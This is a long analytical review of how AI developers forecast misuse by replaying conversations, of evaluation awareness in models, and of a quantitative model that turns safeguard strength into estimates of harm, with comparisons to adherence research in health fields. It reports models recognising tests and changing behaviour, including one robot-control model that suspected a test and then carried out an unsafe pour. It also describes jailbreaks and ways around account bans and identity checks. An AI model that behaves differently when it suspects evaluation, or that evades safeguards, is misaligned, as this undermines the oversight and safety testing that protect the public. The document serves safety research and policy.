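To find out where the errors came from, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model are then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap must come from the simulated environment. The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that its software for generating answers differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. If that is right, later forecasts should be noticeably better.

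Tools are harder to reproduce. A coding agent may read hundreds of files, run programs and send requests over a network, and its next step depends on the results. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had worked with Codex, its coding agent. This second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

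The team then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without those aids, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Fooling a judge is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, but it suggests the method may still work when tools are involved.

OpenAI has kept using simulation. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks before releasing Astra and found about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tasks came from OpenAI's staff, so the result is little evidence of how Astra responds to someone who wants to commit a crime.

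How easily outsiders can check these later forecasts depends on how OpenAI publishes them. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, the blogger thezvi found the graph of the simulation results hard to read. If OpenAI published a table of forecasts and added the observed rates a month later, outsiders could see how accurate the forecasts were.

### Models that recognise a test

Another reason to replay real conversations is that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from simulated deployments. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer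 in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved students with school assignments or people informally trying out the model.

These percentages measure how often a model can recognise a test when asked. Far fewer models mention this unprompted. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. The conventional tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating on tasks, mathematics and programming, but not refusals, so the near-perfect recognition rate may not apply to the benchmarks that measure adherence to misuse policies. Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations, should be harder to recognise as tests.

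Open-weight models are much worse at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Some of the models' apparent skill was sensitivity to format. When the researchers varied format independently of purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models that had done well dropped to chance.

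The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt insisted that the situation was real. The lower rate with a grader therefore doesn't establish that models behave better in tests, since both introductions may have made them more careful. Telling a model about a grader is also only a rough substitute for the model working out from small clues that it is being tested.

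*SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, found that 24% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's episodes were unsafe when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the tasks that arouse it may also be the ones whose danger is easiest to see. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, then poured the liquid as instructed.

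Even without proof that awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, the possibility can make a test unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often voiced suspicions of being tested. A model that never mentions a test may still have noticed one. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

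### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can replay the public WildChat conversations, which come from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their transcripts. Williams and colleagues tested this by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance, but a regulator would want stronger evidence before treating one product differently from another.

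*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks than for the others. This is unsurprising, since WildChat is mostly short chats. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

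Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which graders use to judge whether it meant to mislead. In this study, leaving out the reasoning raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Public collections of prompts, unlike private logs, allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. For the 11 models in both rankings, the resulting order almost perfectly matched one based on Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings might reflect general quality more than anything to do with serious misuse, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge hardly changed the order,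 but the replacement was also an OpenAI model.

How the collection was assembled is a bigger problem for measuring misuse. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how response times affect users, notes that the largest public release, WildChat-4.8M, excludes conversations flagged as toxic. Some misuse might well pass this filter, such as a polite request for a phishing email. But an evaluator who uses the release to measure how often a model helps with hate or violence will be missing many of the relevant conversations.

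The collection also contains a lot of automated traffic. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found large families of nearly identical prompts from bots, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) discarded everything after August 2024 because of huge, irregular spikes in activity. One busy bot could shift a rate measured in single digits per 100,000. The conversations also came from ChatGPT users, and so far only OpenAI has compared WildChat forecasts with real rates, using its own models. Nobody knows whether the method works as well for Claude or Gemini, though Anthropic and Google could find out from their own logs.

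### Evidence from other developers

No independent group appears to have repeated OpenAI's forecasts, and only a company with its own deployment logs could repeat them in full. Some recent work tests parts of the idea.

Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, adopted the comparison of test awareness in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It counted how often its Beam model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and on WildChat prompts, which represented ordinary use. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Reflection regards that as possibly a good sign. The report didn't forecast how often Beam would misbehave after release. Such a forecast would be very hard to check because the developer of an open-weight model doesn't see what people do with their copies.

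*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulation with real use for customer-service agents. Its simulation generates both the customers' messages and the agent's replies. It correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of an agent but reversed the middle two. The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. In 89% of real conversations, the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Replaying real messages avoids this problem but is possible only when those messages are available.

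### Rare misuse and determined users

The categories in OpenAI's study occur between a few times and a few hundred times in 100,000 replies. The misuse that worries governments most is probably much rarer. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model gave someone dangerous help once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. At the same rate, a deployed service with 100 million conversations a day would give dangerous help about ten times a day.

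Larger samples would help. So would oversampling suspicious conversations and then correcting the rates, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Neither solves the problem of users who adapt, because a replay fixes the requests in advance, as OpenAI's rerun of GAO's prompts on Astra did. OpenAI presents simulation as a complement to red-teaming, in which people keep trying new requests.

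The sample also leaves out much of the traffic in which serious misuse is likely. It excludes the API, Codex, business accounts, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, and users who have opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A person planning a crime has good reason to opt out. GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding tool, and the ChatGPT study would have excluded the equivalent traffic at OpenAI.

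Even within the sample, policy violations are only a rough guide to harm, and the grader that counts them can be wrong. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI traced a poor score on hate to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policies allow.

New abilities can also attract requests that the old logs don't contain. People who asked GPT-5.2 to break into a well-protected network would mostly have got poor results, and many would have stopped asking. Replaying their conversations using Astra could show how it responds to those requests, but not how many more people will make them once they learn that it can carry them out.

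## How is a safeguard's strength turned into an estimate of harm?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm its safeguards will prevent. That depends partly on how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will keep trying and how much damage they could do. Refusal rates and forecasts of policy violations don't include these quantities. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a way to combine them with red-teaming results. The team included staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

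The method measures a safeguard's strength by how much of an attacker's time it takes up. An attacker will work on an attack for only a limited time, so a week lost to refusals and banned accounts leaves a week less for everything else. The paper considers novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

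### The inputs

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts in a year | Expert estimates |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert estimates |
| T | Time an actor is willing to spend, which varies between people | Expert estimates |
| p(t) | Chance of success after t days: p_none without the AI, p_pre with an unguarded AI, p_post with a guarded one | Expert estimates, plus capability tests for p_pre; p_post follows from the other inputs |
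| Q | Harmful requests an actor makes per day with an unguarded AI | Expert estimates and capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time lost to safeguards over r requests | Red-teaming |

To measure E(r), experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole path to the harm. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, and the developer combines and extrapolates these curves.

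Account bans have to be measured separately, because a tester who keeps losing accounts has little time left to look for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time it would take to get a replacement account. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. Some ways of getting around them are illegal, so experts have to estimate how much faster a criminal would be.

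### The equations

The annual risk, with or without the AI, is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how common each value of T is. The integral gives the average chance of success across all actors. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successful attacks, and multiplying by D gives the expected damage. The uplift from a guarded AI is then the difference between two risks:

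U = R_post − R_none

The paper's equation for R_none contains p_pre instead of p_none. This appears to be a misprint, because the definitions beside it use p_none for a world without the AI. Taken literally, the equation would mean calculating uplift by subtracting the risk posed by an AI without safeguards. Safeguards can only slow people down in this model, so the uplift could never be above zero.

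The last equation connects the red-teaming results to the chance of success:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With an unguarded AI, an actor gets r requests answered in r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take E(r) days longer. The rule assumes that the same answers give him the same chance of success, however long they took to get.

### An invented example

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million of damage. Half spend 20 days on it and half spend 60. Each day of work adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 0.1 points with an unguarded AI. Each person makes five requests a day.

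The first safeguard adds 0.2 days to each request. Five requests now take two days instead of one, so in 20 days an attacker gets only as far as he would have in 10 days with the unguarded AI. The second safeguard causes a single five-day delay, which leaves the same attacker 15 useful days out of the 20.

| Situation | Success after 20 days | Success after 60 days | Mean success | Expected harm per year |
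|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | $8 million |
| Unguarded AI | 2% | 6% | 4% | $40 million |
| 0.2 days lost per request | 1% | 3% | 2% | $20 million |
| 5 days lost once | 1.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% | $35 million |

The unguarded AI adds $32 million a year to expected harm. With a delay on every request, it adds $12 million, and with the single obstacle it adds $27 million. The delay therefore removes about 63% of the added harm, and the obstacle about 16%. These percentages don't depend on the number of attackers, a, or the damage, D, because both multiply every row equally. A developer can compare two safeguards without knowing either number, but needs both to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

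### Why a recurring delay matters more

A recurring delay takes more total time in a longer project. The 60-day attacker gets 150 requests answered and loses 30 days to the first safeguard but only five to the second.

An attacker with a universal jailbreak faces one delay instead of a delay for each request. Finding the jailbreak might take five days, and afterwards every request goes through. The hypothetical developer in the paper retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it knows about. If this stops the jailbreak after one day of use, the attacker spends five days searching for every five requests, or one day per request. Mean success then falls to about 0.7%, compared with 3.5% if the jailbreak had kept working.

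That is slightly below the 0.8% for attackers without AI, which shows a flaw in the last equation. An attacker who lost that much time would do better to stop using the AI, so his chance shouldn't fall below p_none. The equation has no such floor, so it can make a guarded AI appear to reduce risk.

In this example, quick patching prevents more harm than making the jailbreak somewhat harder to find, but only if the developer notices the jailbreak within a day. This may be difficult in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledges that jailbreaks found through its bounty programme and outside red-teaming took longer to fix than the company had hoped.

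A developer who enters only the average delay can also underestimate the risk. Suppose half the attackers lose no time because a friend gives them a jailbreak, and the other half lose 0.4 days per request. The average delay is still 0.2 days, but mean success is 2.7% instead of 2%, because the half with the jailbreak succeed as often as if there were no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues rightly define E(r) as varying between people, but the equation treats it as a single number.

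Developers and governments might also use the curve to compare jailbreaks that take many requests, by how far each one lowers E(r). They have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, as Anthropic noted when it published a proposal for rating attacks on Fable 5's safeguards.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and concede that some are false. They argue that a developer can still make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

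The model uses a fixed number of attempts, so it doesn't account for any rise when a capable AI becomes available. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) counts this rise separately, as "volume uplift". If the AI in the example encouraged five more people a year to try, expected harm with the first safeguard would rise from $20 million to $30 million, and the uplift would nearly double, from $12 million to $22 million. A developer could enter a higher value for *a*, but it would need to know how many more people will try because of the AI. Published accounts of misuse, such as the selected cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, don't provide that number.

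The expected number of successes depends little on the assumption that attempts are independent. Ten attempts a year with a 2% chance each give an expected 0.2 successes, whether or not the attempts are connected. Connections mainly affect how the successes cluster. If ten people share one jailbreak, several may succeed in the same year after years with none, which could be much worse for hospitals or insurers than the same harm spread evenly. The expected total changes only if one attempt alters the chances of the others, for example when an attacker publishes his method.

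The model also assumes that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling* includes "target uplift", where AI lets attackers go after larger, more valuable and better-defended victims, which would raise D. The model could also overestimate harm by counting a ban only as lost days, since a visit from the police might end the attempt altogether. These errors may partly cancel, but not necessarily.

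Another assumption is that attackers spread a fixed number of requests over each day and gain nothing from asking more. In its February report, Anthropic likewise expects that a novice building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and then work without the AI. If that is possible, a jailbreak that works for one afternoon might be enough.

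Results also depend on the set of test requests. Safeguards barely slow someone who gets most of what he needs from answers the policy allows, which may be how GAO's investigators got an attack plan from ChatGPT. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a representative set is hard to write when there are many routes to a harm, and suggest testing the easiest or most innocent-looking ones.

### Are red-teamers as good as real attackers?

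E(r) is conservative only if red-teamers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. The paper recommends hiring testers with a record of getting around safeguards, paying large bonuses for success, and excluding the company's shareholders, who would profit from a release. Testers get at least the resources of a novice attacker, including a cash budget and whatever jailbreaks are for sale. The developer also drops testers who do much worse than the others.

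The average participant's curve is probably enough for estimating what individuals can do, since most novices are not expert jailbreakers. But many more people can attack a released model than are on any red team, and they can share what they learn. If one of the four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 had posted the method online, the average curve would have been a poor guide to what everyone else could do the next day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release and search the internet and black markets for new methods, as attackers would.

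### Where adherence enters the argument

The model is part of a safety case, in which evidence supports smaller claims and these support a main claim. It follows the five steps of the AISI Principles. The main claim is that the AI doesn't raise a particular kind of risk above a set threshold. Two of the supporting claims concern adherence. One is that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, and the other is that the safeguards stay in place and keep working.

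The hypothetical developer supports the first claim by saying that the tested and deployed systems differ in only one way. In the test, patching runs after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, while in deployment it runs only every 24 hours. Faster patching makes the tested system stronger, although Clymer and colleagues call this difference conservative. The deployed system is at best as strong as the tested one, and only if real attackers gain nothing from a fourth answer in a day.

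The second claim has less evidence behind it, only the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. This evidence doesn't account for mistakes by the developer, which are probably a more common reason for a safeguard not to run.

Anthropic made such a mistake in its February 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 report disclosed that its classifiers had not run on traffic from people who give feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026, and covered about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people. The February report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" while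 the gap was open. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that the risk rating worsened after the disclosure, though to no higher than "low".

The gap may have caused no harm, since people hired to rate chatbot answers seem unlikely to include many would-be terrorists, and 50,000 is a small fraction of Claude's users. But p_post was the wrong curve for all of them. In the invented example, if one attacker in ten reaches an unguarded product, mean success rises from 2% to 2.2%. If all of them reach it, mean success rises to 4%, and the safeguards on the other products make no difference.

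More red-teaming would probably not have found this fault. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme attack a version of the model that the company sets up for them, so they can find weaknesses in its classifiers but can't tell whether a classifier is missing elsewhere. Anthropic also sends identical test prompts to its own platform and to those of Amazon and Google, and checks that each blocks the same content. This tests adherence directly, but it can reveal a missing classifier only on the platforms it includes.

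Developers can also change safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report included offline monitoring as a way to discover jailbreaks in use. By February 2026 the company had "de-emphasized" it because the results were not actionable enough. It had also agreed to let one large life sciences company have up to 10,000 users without the classifiers. Both decisions may be sensible, but a safety case written in May 2025 would no longer describe the system accurately.

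### Response time after a safeguard fails

Clymer and colleagues accept that safeguards will sometimes fail and ask how quickly the developer has to react. Their "what if" simulation starts misuse attempts at random times and, on a chosen day, releases a universal jailbreak that makes the guarded AI behave like the unguarded one. They ran the simulation many times and averaged the results.

Risk rises quickly after the jailbreak appears and eventually levels off at a higher rate. The rise takes time because the attackers still have work left to do. A 60-day attacker from the example who has lost 0.2 days per request has a 1.5% chance of success after 30 days. If the safeguard then fails for good, his remaining 30 days add twice as much to that chance, bringing it to 4.5% instead of 3%. If the developer repairs the safeguard after ten days, his final chance is 3.5%.

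In the paper's simulation, which uses illustrative values, the annual risk takes three months to pass the threshold. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem, restricting access to the model if necessary, so it would act in time. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month period as arbitrary. A developer facing a different threat or with a more capable model would have to run its own simulation.

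The published pseudo-code appears to contain an error. For an attempt already under way when the jailbreak appears, it adds the progress made before the jailbreak to a total that already includes it. In the example, this gives the attacker 6% instead of 4.5%, the same as if there had been no safeguard. If the same code produced the paper's graph, the threshold would take longer than three months to reach, so the error overstates the risk.

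A more serious problem is that the three months start when the safeguard fails, while the promised one month starts when the developer finds out. The developer therefore has two months to detect the failure, but Anthropic's missing classifier went unfixed for eleven months. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers. If people are waiting for one to appear, risk will rise sooner.

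A month is far too long for fast attacks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such threats for future work. One data theft by the ShinyHunters network, for example, took hours. The developer of a model that can carry out such attacks has to rely on safeguards that stop the first attempt.

### Use by developers and later models

AI companies do not appear to have adopted the full model. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it was difficult to identify a precise target for robustness. The February 2026 report shares some of Clymer and colleagues' reasoning, including the long project and the focus on universal jailbreaks, but it ends with a verbal rating and has no uplift equation. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers and outside researchers have begun to turn safeguard tests into estimates of remaining risk. It suggests varying the inputs to see which matter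 most.

An estimate of harm can depend on inputs that are poorly known. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates which release conditions would keep the added harm from a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year. One input is an AISI evaluation in which the model completed a full chain of attack steps in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation. The paper repeats its calculation for baseline harms of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion a year. If added harm is proportional to the baseline, moving from the lowest baseline to the highest raises the estimated added harm tenfold. According to the paper, its assumptions still need to be checked against historical losses and audited data on safeguards.

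Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to routinely measure uplift in people, which would replace some of the guesswork in p_pre. But the estimate also depends on how many people will attempt mass murder next year, which experiments can't determine.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes Anthropic's August 2026 report on more basic grounds. For misaligned models, Anthropic divides risk into the probability of a problem, the expected harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that nothing prevents. He calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if the parts can be measured. The same applies to a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. The rule for p_post is more informative because it is a claim about attackers that could be false.

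He also expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A safety case offers little protection if the developer can raise the limit on acceptable risk after seeing the estimate. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and warn that very conservative inputs could cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

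### Has anyone compared a forecast with observed harm?

No published comparison appears to exist between the output of an uplift model and the harm that followed. The nearest checks concern earlier steps.

In May 2025 Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or less. By February 2026 it knew of none. This supports the forecast, although the company can count only jailbreaks it has heard of. In a footnote in its February report, the company wrote that it would treat a classifier outage that let harmful answers through like a period with a universal jailbreak, but worse, and that it expected such outages to be rare. The classifiers were off for the people who gave feedback throughout the period the report reviewed.

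In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters with a strong general record predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a concern for the uplift model, which takes most of its inputs from specialists. The forecasters also estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold gain in laboratory skill, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. In the uplift model, a fivefold rise in p(t) means five times the risk. The forecast and the model can be consistent, because laboratory skill is only one part of p(t), but a developer who entered a trial result directly as the rise in p(t) would probably overestimate the harm.

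For the worst harms, comparing forecasts directly with outcomes could take generations. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would do little to show which rate was right. Fraud and network intrusions happen often enough to test a forecast within a year or two, if someone publishes it in advance and counts the losses afterwards.

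## Why can adherence and recorded harm fail to move together?

If following a safeguard's design reduces misuse, systems with better adherence should have less recorded harm, other things being equal. No published study appears to have measured both across enough AI systems to test this. Researchers in health, education and criminal justice have often compared adherence with outcomes in their own programmes, and have found anything from a strong relation to almost none.

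### Prevention programmes and psychotherapy

Much of the evidence for a strong relation comes from programmes that try to prevent drug use, bullying and similar problems among children and teenagers. Durlak and DuPre (2008), in *Implementation Matters*, reviewed research on 542 such programmes. In 45 (76%) of the 59 studies they examined individually, better implementation went with significantly better results on at least half of the outcomes. That threshold is fairly low, since a study could meet it even if implementation made no detectable difference to the other half.

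The remaining studies came from five meta-analyses, which pool results across studies. An effect size expresses how much better participants did than a comparison group, usually in standard deviations. Mentoring programmes that monitored their own implementation had a mean effect size of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for those that didn't. In drug prevention, the effect size was 0.34 higher for well-implemented programmes than for poorly implemented ones. The mentoring figures are weaker evidence than they look, because an organisation that monitors its staff probably has other advantages, such as more money.

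Across 46 US drug-prevention programmes in the review, the mean effect size was only 0.02, and in 21 of them the comparison group ended up using fewer drugs than the participants. The researchers estimated that the effect would have been 0.24 if staff had delivered every programme consistently and intensively and the comparison groups had received no other drug education. Part of that projected increase comes from removing the comparison groups' other drug education rather than from better delivery. Similarly, a new AI classifier will seem to achieve little if the model it protects already refuses most of the requests the classifier would block.

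*Evaluating the implementation fidelity to a successful nurse-led model (INTERCARE)* (Guerbaai, DeGeest and colleagues, 2023) measured an outcome closer to harm, unplanned hospital transfers, in eleven Swiss nursing homes that had adopted a programme to prevent them. Higher overall fidelity to the programme was associated with fewer transfers (odds ratio 0.65, where 1 would mean no relation), but the result only just reached significance (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.99). The relation was much stronger for one component, planning residents' end-of-life care in advance (odds ratio 0.24). An overall adherence score can therefore hide which part of a programme matters.

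Correctional programmes resemble AI safeguards in that some of the people they target would prefer them to fail. Taxman (2014), in *Building effective service delivery mechanisms for justice-involved individuals*, describes a review of 273 studies that found larger effects in programmes with higher integrity. Integrity in that review covered several features, including a specific treatment model, trained staff and an evaluator's involvement, so the result can't show which of them helped. Another review she describes found no significant effect from drug testing during treatment, the component most like monitoring.

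In *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, Webb, Derubeis and Barber (2010) pooled studies of whether psychotherapy patients improve more when therapists keep to the treatment manual. One explanation they offer for the results is that adherence and competence play little role in symptom change. They also warn that findings differed a lot between studies, so the averages need cautious reading.

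Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, looked at the same question in psychotherapy for children and adolescents. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* reports that they found a statistically significant but tiny effect of adherence, at 0.096, and calculates that adherence explains less than 1% of the differences in outcome. Collyer and colleagues accepted only studies with independent or well-checked ratings of the therapists, so careless measurement probably doesn't fully explain the small effect.

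Correlations with outcome vary more for competence, meaning how skilfully the therapist delivers the treatment. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* lists meta-analytic correlations from 0.03 to 0.38, the highest being for cognitive-behavioural therapy for depression. A correlation of 0.38 would explain about 14% of the variation in patients' outcomes. For a classifier, competence corresponds to recall, while running on every request corresponds only to adherence.

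The fields may disagree partly because they compare different ranges of adherence. Some prevention studies compare schools that barely ran a programme with schools that ran it well, whereas therapy trials usually compare therapists who have all had training and supervision. Both kinds of comparison are possible with AI systems. Connecting a classifier that engineers forgot to connect is like delivering a programme that a school had skipped, and should affect misuse much more than raising a model's compliance with its written rules from 97% to 99%.

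Neither field is a good guide to how much adherence AI safeguards need. Durlak and DuPre note that prevention programmes have often achieved positive results with implementation of around 60%, and that few studies exceeded 80%. But attackers, unlike pupils in a prevention programme, look for what was left out, so the last few percentage points of coverage might be the most valuable.

### Three statistical problems

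A real effect can produce a weak correlation if adherence hardly varies. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of therapy for anxious young people, every therapist's average adherence score was above the minimum for adequate treatment. Such a study can't show what happens when therapists ignore the manual. Suppose the correlation between adherence and outcome is 0.5 among all therapists, but a study includes only those who adhere closely, whose scores vary 30% as much. The correlation in that study will be about 0.17. Durlak and DuPre suspect this problem in 8 of the 14 studies that did not meet their criterion.

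Leading AI developers plausibly differ too little in adherence for a comparison between them to show whether it predicts misuse, since most run the same layers of refusals, classifiers and monitoring. There are also very few of these developers. With four companies, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adherence varies much more if open-weight models are included, because users can remove the refusals those models were trained to give. But nobody has logs of what people do with open-weight models, so their misuse can't be counted.

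Noisy measurement also weakens correlations. Holtrop, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, built a detailed scale for scoring how closely trainers followed a parenting programme. In the pilot, two raters watched the same sessions and agreed poorly on 15 of the items, even though one of them was leading the study. The standard correction for such noise is

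observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of adherence score × reliability of harm score)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences. If the true correlation is 0.5, the adherence score has a reliability of 0.5 and the harm score one of 0.3, the observed correlation will be about 0.19.

AI measurements are probably at least this noisy. In Rhodes and Singer's test, one outside model gave GPT-4o almost twice the violation rate that another did, and records of harm are noisier still. Who does the scoring also matters. In one drug-prevention study that Durlak and DuPre reviewed, the staff's own reports of implementation were unrelated to all three outcomes, while independent observers' ratings were related to all three. A second study found the same pattern for two of three outcomes. Few studies have made this comparison, but these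 results give some reason to expect that companies' statements about their own safeguards will predict misuse less well than outside inspections.

For AI systems, the most serious problem is that companies put stronger safeguards where the risk is higher, which can reverse the correlation between adherence and recorded harm. In the invented example below, a company offers both a simple writing assistant and a model that is very good at hacking.

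| Product | Misuse attempts | Share stopped | Successful misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking-capable model, strong safeguards | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| Writing assistant, weak safeguards | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| Hacking-capable model, if it had weak safeguards | 1,000 | 40% | 600 |

The useful comparison is between the first and third rows, but the third describes a case that never happened. Someone who sees only the first two rows will conclude that strong safeguards go with more than three times as much misuse. This problem almost certainly affects real data, because developers' safety frameworks require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, as with Anthropic's ASL-3 measures and OpenAI's cyber restrictions on Astra.

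Outcomes can also affect adherence. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* points out that patients affect how their therapists behave, so a therapist with a difficult patient may score worse. Similarly, a wave of skilled attacks on an AI company's systems could raise misuse and, by exposing weaknesses, lower measured adherence in the same month. The correlation between the two would then overstate the effect of adherence on misuse.

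Some departures from a design also improve results. Three of the studies in Durlak and DuPre's review measured how far staff had adapted a programme, and all three found that adaptation helped. An engineer who blocks a new jailbreak before anyone has changed the written policy makes the system harder to misuse, but an evaluator who counts every mismatch with the policy as a failure would mark the change down.

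### Better detection raises the count

All of the problems so far would remain even if somebody could count every case of misuse. In practice, a provider can count only the cases it finds:

recorded cases = actual cases × share detected

Suppose a provider has 1,000 cases of misuse in one year and detects 20% of them, so it records 200. The next year it improves both its refusals and its monitoring. Misuse halves to 500 cases, but detection rises to 60%, so it records 300. Recorded misuse has risen by half, even though undetected cases have fallen from 800 to 200. Recorded misuse would have fallen only if detection had stayed below 40%.

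Adherence to safeguards can either lower or raise the number of recorded misuse cases. When safeguards work as designed, refusals and blocking classifiers reduce misuse, and monitoring detects more of what remains. If journalists or regulators treat a low count as a sign of safety, they will reward companies that rarely look for misuse and so have little to report.

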